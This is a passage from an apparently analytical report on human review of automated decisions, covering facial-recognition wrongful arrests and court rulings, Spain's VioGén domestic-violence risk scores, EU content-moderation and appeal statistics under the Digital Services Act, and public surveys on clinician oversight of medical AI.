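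| How police found the suspect | Chance that the witness picks an innocent suspect | Chance that a suspect the witness picks is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| A tip unrelated to appearance | 5% | 92% |
| A face search | 40% | 60% |

If a tip led police to a suspect who has a 50 percent chance of being guilty, a witness who picks him out makes his guilt much more likely. The same choice adds little after a face search, because the search already selected him for his resemblance to the culprit. A detective who overlooks this difference counts the resemblance twice, which is another case of correlation neglect, and will be about 92 percent sure of the suspect's guilt when 60 percent would be right.

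Police could restore some of the lineup's value by using fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does. But finding five such people might require another face search.

The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in 2020 is an extreme example. Detectives investigating the theft of watches from a shop had a still from its security video. The software ranked Williams's old driver's license photo ninth among its candidates. Police then showed a photo lineup to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. The software, the examiner and the contractor had all relied on one poor image.

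In Porcha Woodruff's case, the witness was a carjacking victim in Detroit. Police showed him a lineup with an eight-year-old photo of Woodruff, although they could have used a newer one, and he identified her. When officers arrested her in February 2023, she was eight months pregnant, but nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. She spent 10 hours in jail. ACLU (2024) argued in a brief supporting her lawsuit that a witness identification based solely on a face search result is inherently suggestive, meaning the procedure itself steers the witness toward the suspect.

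### Why the known cases do not give an error rate

Kimberlee Williams was visiting a military base in Oklahoma in June 2021 when guards found Maryland warrants for her arrest. Investigators had used facial recognition to identify her as the suspect in a bank fraud. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case. The Daily Record's *'That wasn't me'* (2026) quotes an officer as telling her, "It's very obvious it's you." She had earlier convictions involving checks, which may have made the match seem more convincing.

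The ACLU counts hers as the fourteenth known wrongful arrest in the United States caused by police relying on a false match. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* says that when the Maryland police applied for the warrant, they did not tell the court they had used facial recognition. If police conceal the search, a defendant has no reason to challenge it, and the case may never be counted. Cases in which an innocent person pleads guilty to get out of jail may also go uncounted.

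The ACLU's national count is therefore probably too low. The Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in New York over the last five years, half as many as the ACLU has found nationwide. The two groups may define a case differently, but one legal aid organization would be unlikely to see so many if such arrests were as rare elsewhere as the ACLU's count implies.

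Even a complete count of wrongful arrests would not give an error rate, because nobody publishes the total number of arrests that followed a match for the country as a whole. If police had made 14,000 such arrests, 14 wrongful ones would be 0.1 percent; if they had made 1,400, the rate would be 1 percent. Both rates would be 10 times higher if only one wrongful arrest in 10 came to light. Dividing New York's seven cases by the number of searches would not give the error rate either, because most searches do not end in an arrest.

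The known wrongful arrests are better evidence of how human review fails than of how often it fails. An arrest that someone prevented by checking an alibi would not make the news, so these cases cannot show how many errors reviewers caught.

The Washington Post came closer to measuring routine practice by asking police departments for their records. Forty departments shared some, but 17 of these did not give enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate their matches. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, nearly two-thirds of the other 23 had arrested at least one person identified by AI without independent evidence, which written policies usually forbid. Departments that keep good records and agree to release them may not be typical.

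An arrest can do lasting damage even if the case collapses. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old Jacksonville man who lost $45,000 and had to live apart from his daughter for a time under a court order. A judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should have been removed stayed on the record.

### What the judge decided in *Osorio v. Kilmer*

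The Post's investigation included the police department in Florence, Kentucky, which had arrested people without independent corroboration in four cases. One of those people pleaded guilty, so an uncorroborated match may sometimes be right. The department is now involved in the most important American ruling so far on such arrests.

In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran an image from the security camera through facial recognition software. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the search produced an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man, so at least one result had to be wrong. According to the newsletter's account of the lawsuit, Kilmer chose Osorio without investigating further, although Osorio looked quite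 different from the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge S. Chad Meredith refused on November 6, 2026. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He also found good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had explained how he identified Osorio.

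Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity protects officials from being sued personally unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. If other judges agree with Meredith, an officer who arrests someone on a match alone could have to pay damages as well as face discipline for breaking department rules.

Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not establish any, because the judge had to take Osorio's allegations as true at this stage. Other federal courts do not have to follow a trial judge's decision, and Meredith did not have to say how much corroboration is enough. Trevis Williams's case would be harder under the same principle, because a witness picked him from a lineup. Unless courts recognize that a face match can taint a lineup, a detective could satisfy the rule with a lineup identification that adds very little evidence.

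Other courts have been more lenient with officers. In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's suit against the Detroit officer who handled her case. She called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). But she found that the officer had not known the match was flawed, according to SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest*. This gives officers little reason to check how reliable a match is, because an officer who learns of flaws and goes ahead anyway may be more likely to be held liable than one who never checks.

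In the Ohio case *State v. Tolbert*, a trial court threw out evidence after a detective seeking a warrant described a face match as an "identification" without mentioning the software. An appeals court reversed that order in September 2025, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. A judge who reads a warrant application is another human reviewer, but can weigh the match only if the police disclose where it came from.

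### Detroit's tighter rules

Detroit has changed its rules more than most American cities because of the arrests of Robert Williams and Woodruff. In 2023 the police chief announced that two captains would have to review any arrest warrant in a case that used facial recognition. The 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit bans arrests based on a lineup that follows directly from a face search. It also requires training on the technology's errors and an audit of past cases in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

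The second captain could simply agree with the first, especially if both read the same file. The lineup rule seems more useful because it forces detectives to find evidence that the software did not produce.

Detroit police have run fewer searches since the rules changed, which gives the software fewer chances to pick the wrong person. Some supporters of human review want it to discourage searches in this way. But the drop does not show that the remaining matches are more accurate, and detectives may also have given up searches that would have led them to the right person. To compare these effects, the city would need to know how many cases went unsolved as a result.

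### What police gain

Police value face searches mainly because they can produce a name when there is no other lead. NYPD officials told Gothamist that facial recognition had helped close several high-profile violent cases. The searches can also be fast, which matters most when the danger may continue. In August 2019 a man left rice cookers that looked like bombs in a Manhattan subway station, and the NYPD used a face search to identify him within about an hour.

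According to the department's published figures for 2019, detectives requested 9,850 searches and examiners found 2,510 possible matches, including 68 in murder cases, 66 in rape cases and 277 in felony assaults. Not every possible match solves a crime, and detectives might have identified some of these suspects anyway, but the benefit would be substantial even if only a small share of the matches led to convictions.

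Live facial recognition cameras find people who are already wanted. In a six-month pilot in the London borough of Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). One of those arrested was a registered sex offender who later received a two-year prison sentence. Big Brother Watch (2025) considers scanning so many people disproportionate. It also objects that most people the cameras flag in London are not the serious wanted criminals police say they are looking for.

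In the most ambitious study of the effect on crime, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020. They found that police use of facial recognition was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, and did not widen racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. Cities that bought the technology may have changed their policing in other ways at the same time, and those changes may explain some of the difference in violence.

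All this supports using face searches to generate leads. It is weaker evidence against requiring corroboration, because a detective can still get the name within an hour and then check it. Even when someone is in immediate danger, police can often find and question a person without arresting them on the match alone. The requirement's main harm is that a culprit goes free when a correct match is the only evidence. The number of such cases is unknown, and police are best placed to count them.

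### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

Police also use software to decide whom to protect. In Spain, an officer who takes a report of domestic violence interviews the victim and fills in a standard questionnaire in a system called VioGén. The software estimates the risk of another attack, on a scale that ran from negligible to extreme, and the score determines how much protection the police provide. An officer who thinks the risk is higher can raise the score.

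Officers kept the computed score in 95 percent of cases, according to a 2022 report by Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms. Officials later gave The New York Times a similar figure. These figures are better evidence of routine police practice than the experiments with online workers, because the officers had met the victim and a mistake could lead to her death.

The Times described the case of Lobna Hemid, whom the system rated as low risk after she reported her husband to the police. He killed her seven weeks later. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women, 55 of the victims had received a negligible or low score. But most women who report abuse in Spain get low scores, so some killings would occur in the low-risk groups even if the software ranked women's risk fairly well.

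The 95 percent figure could reflect officers accepting the score without much thought, or considering each case and usually agreeing. An officer who keeps a low score can blame the software if something goes wrong, while one who raises it creates extra work for colleagues. To test whether officers' judgment adds anything, Spain could compare women whose scores officers raised with similar women whose scores they left unchanged. If the first group suffered more repeat attacks despite the extra protection, the officers had probably noticed risks that the software missed.

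Spanish officials acknowledge that VioGén makes mistakes but say it helps police protect women with limited staff and is more consistent than leaving each officer to judge alone. They add that officers are trained to overrule it when the evidence warrants it. The officials may well be right about staffing and consistency, since police would still have to decide whom to protect if they had no software. Their point about overruling is less persuasive, because officers do so in only one case in 20. In 2025 the interior ministry introduced VioGén 2, which no longer has a "negligible" risk category, so women's safety depends a little less on officers correcting the lowest score.

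## Appeals and reversals on online platforms

Online platforms publish more about their decisions than police forces or most insurers do. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report twice a year on what they remove, how many users complain and how often they reverse their decisions. The figures come from the companies themselves, and the European Commission says their reports varied widely in format until February 2026. Still, the figures can be used to check three common beliefs about moderation: that platforms make too many decisions for anyone to review them in advance, that review on appeal makes up for this, and that human moderators understand context better than software does.

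### From upload to outside appeal

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU from January to June 2025, describes how the company checks posts. Rate limits stop accounts that act too fast to be human. Matching tools look for copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. AI classifiers estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. The software may then leave the post up, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Posts go to the front of the reviewers' queue if they could cause serious harm, are spreading quickly or probably break a rule.

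Reviewers also examine posts that users report. They check every formal notice that a post is illegal, apart from duplicates. Facebook received about 650,000 of these notices in the six months. Before Meta launches an automated tool, people check what it would do to current posts. Staff later audit random samples of its decisions.

A user whose post Facebook removes can ask for another review, and so can someone who reported a post that Facebook left up. The EU's Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise these reviews, but they may not have to examine each complaint. Users who lose can go to court or to an independent dispute body certified under Article 21 of the Act. That body asks the platform for the post and decides whether the platform applied its own rules correctly, but the platform does not have to follow its decision. If software removes a post and the user does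 not complain, a person might never look at it.

### The scale of moderation

Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and comments in the EU in those six months, 81 percent of them automatically. It also closed 108.7 million accounts, 97 percent of them automatically. Most of those accounts were probably fake, since Facebook had only about 264 million monthly users in the EU.

TikTok removes even more content. Drecksler (2026) writes in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that the platform removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review.

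Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one in 10 removals on Facebook and Instagram worldwide was wrong. TikTok put the accuracy of its automated decisions in the EU at 97.6 percent for the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. If that figure holds for its roughly 105 million automated removals, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.5 million uploads in those six months. The two estimates do not show that TikTok is more accurate, because the companies may count mistakes differently.

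Meta listed about 7,900 reviewers for the EU's official languages on Facebook and Instagram. Two-thirds of them work in Spanish or Portuguese, and those teams also cover other continents. Another 4,600 reviewers worldwide handle content, such as nudity, that they can judge without knowing the language. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

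### Could people review removals first?

A rule requiring human review before each removal would cover only the posts that software selects for removal. It would not require people to read every post before it appears, which would be impossible. The table shows how many reviewers the rule would require if each spent 30 hours a week reviewing.

| Automated decisions in the EU over six months | Number | Reviewers needed at 30 seconds each | Reviewers needed at five minutes each |
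|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments removed by Facebook, early 2025 | 19.3 million | 210 | 2,100 |
| Uploads removed by TikTok, early 2026 | 97.9 million | 1,050 | 10,500 |
| All accounts closed by Facebook, early 2025 | 105.4 million | 1,100 | 11,300 |
| Accounts closed by Facebook for fraud, early 2025 | 267,000 | 3 | 29 |

Having people review Facebook's removals before they take effect would be expensive, but the volume does not rule it out. More than half of the automated removals of posts were for spam, and exempting those would cut the staff required by more than half. Review would be harder for TikTok. Spending five minutes on each removal would require nearly three times as many moderators as it now has for the EU, plus moderators for its other work.

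These estimates are probably too low because they leave out advertisements and marketplace listings and assume that posts arrive at a steady rate in languages the available reviewers can read. For abusive posts, delay is a bigger obstacle than staffing. The platform could hide a post until a person reviews it, but the platform's decision would then take effect before the review.

The argument that platforms make too many decisions for people to review is weakest when a platform suspends a shopkeeper's account for fraud. Facebook closed about 320,000 accounts in the EU for fraud or deception, counting both automated and human decisions. Users contested about 118,000 such closures, and Facebook restored about 43,000 accounts, or roughly one for every seven or eight it closed. Some of the complaints may have concerned earlier closures. Even if each review took half an hour, about 170 people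 could have checked all the automated closures before they took effect. A scammer could use the delay to cheat more people, so a platform might need to block payments and advertisements immediately while leaving the page up.

Prior review would also give staff a chance to notice when a tool starts to fail. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled false positives.

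### How many mistakes appeals correct

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years. Platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30 percent. Appeals help many people, but the 30 percent rate, like insurers' reversal rates, covers only contested decisions.

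Appeals probably failed to reverse most of Facebook's wrongful removals in the EU. Users there complained about 2.25 million removed posts, between nine and 10 for every 100 that Facebook removed. It restored 786,000 of them, or about three for every 100 removals. A few months later, Meta estimated that one removal in 10 worldwide was wrong. If the same rate applied in the EU, appeals corrected only about a third of the wrongful removals. That share is uncertain, because the EU error rate may have been different and some restored posts may have broken the rules. But it would exceed half only if Facebook made far fewer mistakes in the EU than elsewhere.

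Cost would not prevent Meta from having a person examine every complaint. About 650 reviewers could spend five minutes on each complaint about a removed post or closed account on Facebook in the EU. Meta does not report how many complaints a person examined. It decided half of the complaints about removals on Facebook and Instagram within 54 minutes. This speed is good for users if the decisions are right, but it could mean that reviewers work quickly or that software decides many of the complaints.

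Some users may give up because complaining is difficult. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta does not give users a lawful way to challenge its decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta can still contest that finding.

### What an outside body found

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies certified under the Act, reviews platforms' decisions from outside the companies. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 were eligible, meaning that they fell within its remit and included enough information, and it had decided 10,285 of these by the end of March.

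The Centre ruled for the user in 88 percent of its decisions, mostly by default. In 7,378 cases, or 72 percent, the platform did not supply the disputed content, so the Centre found for the user without establishing whether the platform had made a mistake. When the Centre's staff could see the content, they reversed the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193, a reversal rate of 59 percent.

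| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Reversed after seeing the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Post left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The Centre reversed 55 percent of Facebook's decisions to remove posts, 49 percent of TikTok's and 47 percent of Instagram's. The reversal rate for removals was highest, at 65 percent, for restricted goods and services. In one case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules required. Meta restored the picture about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute.

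Review on appeal works worst for suspended accounts, where users have the most to lose. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. The Centre reports that platforms sometimes cannot find the post and sometimes claim that the law does not cover the dispute. YouTube earlier objected that the Centre's privacy safeguards were inadequate. The Centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, denied this in an interview with Jahangir (2025), *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. YouTube has since signed an agreement to share data.

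If the shopkeeper takes her case to the Centre, she will therefore probably win by default, without anyone examining why the platform suspended her. Decisions take 65 days on average, and even if she wins, she may not get her account back. Meta reported that it implemented 32 percent of outside decisions on Facebook in the first half of 2025.

The Centre's cases are even less typical than ordinary complaints, because its users have already failed to persuade the platform and care enough to try again. It can also be wrong, although it has less reason than the platform to defend the original decision. The Centre is independent but started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, an appeals body that Meta created and funded.

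### Harmful posts that stay up

Users have a reason to appeal when a platform removes their post, but not when it fails to remove their threat or scam. Those failures come to light only if someone else reports the post and then contests the platform's refusal to act.

People who had reported Facebook content in the EU made 1.94 million complaints about posts that stayed up. Facebook then removed about 190,000 posts, so roughly 10 percent of these complaints succeeded, compared with 35 percent of complaints about removals. Perhaps people often report posts that are offensive but allowed. The company's reviewers may also be more reluctant to remove a post than to restore one.

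The Appeals Centre found more mistakes in decisions to leave posts up than in decisions to remove them. It reversed 71 percent of Instagram's decisions to leave a post up, 63 percent of TikTok's, 55 percent of Facebook's and 53 percent of YouTube's. The reversal rate was 80 percent for suspected scams (based on only 45 cases), 70 percent for posts reported as hate speech and 31 percent for misinformation.

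Campaign groups brought many of these disputes, and they may have chosen the clearest violations. Three groups accounted for more than 1,000 of the posts the Centre examined, and it overturned the platform's decision in 68 percent of their cases. Without those cases, the reversal rate for posts the platform had left up would still be slightly under 60 percent. One of the groups, digiQ, submitted mostly Slovak hate speech that had escaped automated filters or that nobody at the platform had assessed. The Centre agreed with digiQ in 84 percent of its cases.

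Even a successful dispute often changes nothing. Another group submitted to the Centre hundreds of racist comments that appeared on Instagram around a Champions League match in March 2026. The Centre had examined 20 of them and found that all 20 broke Meta's rules, but several were still online when it published its report. The Centre's chief executive argues in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) that such rulings still matter because they reveal recurring failures to regulators.

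A rule requiring review before removal would not catch any of these posts, because the software never proposed to remove them. The rule could make the problem worse if platforms moved reviewers from handling user reports to checking removals. Posts that nobody reports are even harder to count. Meta estimates how common harmful content is by having samples labeled, but the result depends on who labels them. Meta attributed an apparent increase in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to changes in its reviewers' training and procedures.

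### Do people judge context better?

Enarsson's *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised* (2025) argues that people are better than software at recognizing irony, intent and cultural references, though software handles volume better. Automated tools have removed drag queens' posts because the tools misclassified phrases the community uses among itself. Software can also miss coded hatred, such as the number 88, which neo-Nazis use to mean "Heil Hitler".

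Facebook's figures seem to support her at first. The table compares types of content that software mostly removed with types that people mostly removed. The last column covers Facebook, Instagram and TikTok together.

| Reason for removal | Removed automatically by Facebook | Facebook complaints that restored the post | Removals reversed by the Appeals Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% | 48% |
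| Restricted goods and services | 71% | 39% | 65% |
| Hate speech | 49% | 12% | 45% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% | 43% |
| Violence | 11% | 16% | 60% |

Facebook restored far fewer posts when people had made most of the original decisions. But the Appeals Centre disagreed with removals for hate speech and harassment almost as often as with removals for nudity. Perhaps Facebook's reviewers readily correct software that has misread a photograph but defer to a colleague's judgment of an insult. Or people who post abuse may often complain about removals they deserved. The Centre's samples are small, with 40 harassment cases and 20 about violence. Neither set of figures establishes that people judge context better. Careful reviewers may also disagree about the right answer in such cases.

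Meta, by contrast, told the Guardian that in its own tests, its newest AI systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta did not break down the error figure in its statement, so the AI could still have done worse than people on satire or in some languages.

Software can also use context that reviewers may overlook. Meta (2026) describes an account that someone accessed from a new location before changing the password and editing the profile. Each step looked harmless to a person reviewing the account, but the AI identified the combination as a sign that a hacker had taken it over. Software is better at spotting such patterns, although people may still be better at judging jokes.

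### Replacing moderators with AI

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderation companies as AI systems proved better than its existing methods. Those companies include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said AI can take over repetitive reviews of graphic material and adapt when scammers or drug dealers change tactics. In one early test, its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Meta said people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

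By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company wanted AI to handle more than 90 percent of the work for certain types of content by the end of the year.

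TikTok has made similar cuts. In August 2025, it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). The company points out that automation already accounts for over 97 percent of its video removals worldwide. But the moderators' job includes finding what the software missed, so this figure does not show that they were unnecessary. Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that layoffs at TikTok and Meta have affected hundreds more workers in Ireland and Spain.

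The best evidence against Meta's approach comes from its own staff. Employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the AI often removed posts it should have left up, especially in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one employee who described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. These employees can see problems that don't show up in averages, but they may fear for their jobs, and their accounts do not show how common the mistakes are. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional and notes that users can appeal.

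APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that the cuts could be most dangerous in countries where online abuse has already led to violence. It cites the social network X, where researchers found that slurs against gay men and transgender people rose by about 60 percent after Elon Musk bought the company and dismissed much of its safety staff. That is weak evidence about AI moderation, because Musk also let banned users return and relaxed moderation.

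### Moderators' working conditions

Human moderation also harms the people who do it. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok videos for three years, told Elton that the work involved pornography, terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. When software removes the most obvious cases, moderators have to watch less of this material. Harrison Dupré notes that Meta has outsourced moderation to low-paid workers in Kenya, whose employer, Sama, has been accused of running a "sweatshop".

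Working conditions limit how well people can review posts. Meta describes weeks of training and round-the-clock psychological support, but its report gives neither the time reviewers have for each post nor any daily quota. A moderator who had to decide 400 cases in six hours would have 54 seconds for each, which may be enough to judge a nude photograph but not a political joke or a 10-minute video.

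Human review is also limited in languages with few reviewers. Meta had 635 German-speaking reviewers for Facebook and Instagram in the EU but only three who spoke Latvian, although Facebook had 1.1 million monthly users in Latvia. Three people working 40 hours a week cannot cover every hour of the week. Meta had one reviewer for Maltese and none for Irish. If the Maltese-speaking reviewer removes a post and its author complains, Meta has no other Maltese speaker on that team to reconsider the decision.

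It is hard to judge from reversal rates how well automated moderation works in a given language. Facebook later restored 24.7 percent of the Maltese posts it had removed automatically, the highest share for any EU language, but only 6.3 percent of the Irish ones. The software may handle Irish better, or there may have been nobody to notice its mistakes. Meta says its new AI systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while its earlier moderation covered about 80 languages. Even mediocre software could be an improvement for speakers of the smallest languages, but Meta would still need people who know those languages to check whether it works.

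## What patients, the public and reviewers say in surveys

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup reported that just over half of American adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override them. Gallup had surveyed more than 5,000 adults and more than 1,000 primary care clinicians. According to *蓋洛普最新民調* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the poll, nearly half of the public said a clinician's involvement would make them more comfortable, more than chose privacy, safety or cost. Without a clinician, trust fell sharply for tasks such as choosing drugs and reading scans.

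*Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that only 36 percent of clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 points below the share of patients who said they were. The real gap may be smaller, because the patients' figure is for AI that a clinician can overrule. The news reports do not attach that condition to the clinicians' estimate, so some clinicians may have been thinking of AI that decides alone.

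The poll shows support for giving clinicians authority over the AI, but not necessarily for requiring them to review every decision, because a clinician who "can review and override" a decision might examine every case or rarely step in. More than four in ten adults were uncomfortable or unsure even with a clinician in charge.

### How the question changes the answer

The Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults a similar question in June 2026 and got a less favorable answer. Sixty percent would be uncomfortable with a provider who relied on AI to diagnose and treat them, and 30 percent would be comfortable, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). The two polls may be consistent, because a provider who "relied on" AI sounds like one who has stopped checking it, while in Gallup's question someone could check it.

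The polls also differ on whether people are becoming more accepting of medical AI. Gallup found rising comfort, according to Vaidya's *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (2026). Pew's 60 percent is unchanged from its 2022 survey of 11,004 adults. An Ohio State University poll found that openness to AI in people's own care had fallen from 52 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in January 2026, according to HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026). In *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), Verasight asked whom people would trust with particular tasks.

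| Poll | Date and sample | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Published November 2026; over 5,000 adults | AI decides, and a clinician can override it | Over half comfortable |
| Pew | June 2026; 3,488 adults | Provider relies on AI for diagnosis and treatment | 60% uncomfortable |
| Pew | Same survey | AI makes insurance decisions | 46% want no AI; 5% would accept AI alone |
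| Ohio State | January 2026; 1,007 adults | AI as part of their own care | 42% open to it |
| Verasight | May 2026; 1,000 adults | Who may adjust their medicines | 63% trust only a human provider |

Support for a human-review rule is clearest for insurance decisions. Five percent of people would let AI make these decisions by itself, while 26 percent would let it translate health information without human review. But 46 percent wanted no AI in insurance decisions at all. The usual state law, which lets software recommend a denial that a clinician approves, would not satisfy that 46 percent.

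Who employs the reviewer also matters. At least half of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies handle AI in health care, while a quarter felt that way about doctors. People who ask for human review may be picturing their own doctor, but the laws on coverage decisions generally provide for review by a clinician who works for the insurer or its contractor.

*AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension* reports on a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells software and reference tools to hospitals. It found that seven in 10 patients are comfortable with AI being part of obtaining prior authorizations. This is compatible with Pew's findings, because obtaining an authorization is the doctor's side of the process. Patients can welcome software that helps their doctor fill in an insurer's forms and still object to software that refuses the request.

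Opinions also vary with income. In Pew's survey, 43 percent of higher-income adults were comfortable with AI in their diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22 percent of lower-income adults. If human review became a paid service, many of the patients who most want it could not afford it.

### What a clinician's presence is worth to patients

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to make trade-offs, whereas people answering a poll can ask for every safeguard at once. Participants imagined that they had a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. They saw six pairs of possible visits and picked one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied six features of the visits to estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a visit.

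| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
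| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 points |

Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, concludes in the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* that performance mattered more to people than a human in the loop. That is true when AI worse than a general practitioner is compared with AI better than a specialist, but few hospitals would buy the worse system. Replacing AI that matches a general practitioner with AI that beats a specialist added 13.4 points, less than the effect of having a clinician present.

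Other safeguards also made people more willing to use the AI. If the effects simply add up, FDA approval and a local hospital's certification together raise willingness by 18.9 points, about as much as a clinician does. This gives some support to Huq's view that audits of a whole system could replace a reviewer in each case, at least for winning acceptance. However, the study estimated average effects and did not report results for particular combinations.

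The experiment left out the main drawbacks of review. The researchers told participants that every visit cost the same, and they did not vary waiting time. Someone who prefers a visit with a clinician might choose differently if it meant waiting another three weeks. The result does not apply directly to an insurer's reviewer whom the patient never meets, either, because a clinician in the room can also look at the rash and answer questions.

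### Whether review makes a decision seem fairer

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, found 14 studies that compared how fair people consider decisions made by humans and by algorithms, with mixed results. Participants in one study rated algorithms as fairer for university admissions. In several others, participants favored human decisions, including in criminal justice, and some studies found no difference. One study suggested that human oversight made an algorithm's decisions seem fairer, though people still preferred decisions made entirely by humans.

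*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes another experiment, in which the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did. The 2021 review reports that people rated an algorithm as fairer when they could adjust its allocation of resources themselves. These findings fit the argument for being heard. People may care more about influencing a decision than about whether an employee they never meet has approved it. That would favor review on appeal over prior review, but the conclusion is tentative because there are few studies and one of them points the other way.

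The results from medicine may not apply to arrests or removed posts. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, stresses that fairness ratings depend on the field, the task and the stakes. In a 2018 experiment it describes, Americans rated human and algorithmic decisions about equally for mechanical tasks such as scheduling work. For hiring and evaluating employees, they considered the algorithm less fair because it lacked intuition, and some found being assessed by a machine dehumanizing. People might likewise accept software that deletes copies of a known terrorist video but object when it judges a joke, although the experiment did not test content moderation.

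People may not see a human decision by police as fairer than an automated one. In an experiment cited in the 2021 review, ratings of the procedural fairness of automated and human police decisions depended on whether people's social group was represented. Adding another officer to check a face match might do little to reassure residents who feel that the police do not represent them.

These results don't show whether people value review that adds nothing. Bracic and colleagues told participants only that a clinician would be present, not what the clinician would do, and this alone made a visit more attractive. Participants probably assumed that the clinician would examine the rash. Researchers could test whether the quality of review matters to people by telling some participants that the reviewer reads the whole file, and others that the reviewer spends a few seconds on each case and almost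 never changes the result. If both groups gave the same ratings, it would mean that they were responding to the mere appearance of review.

### What clinicians say about checking AI

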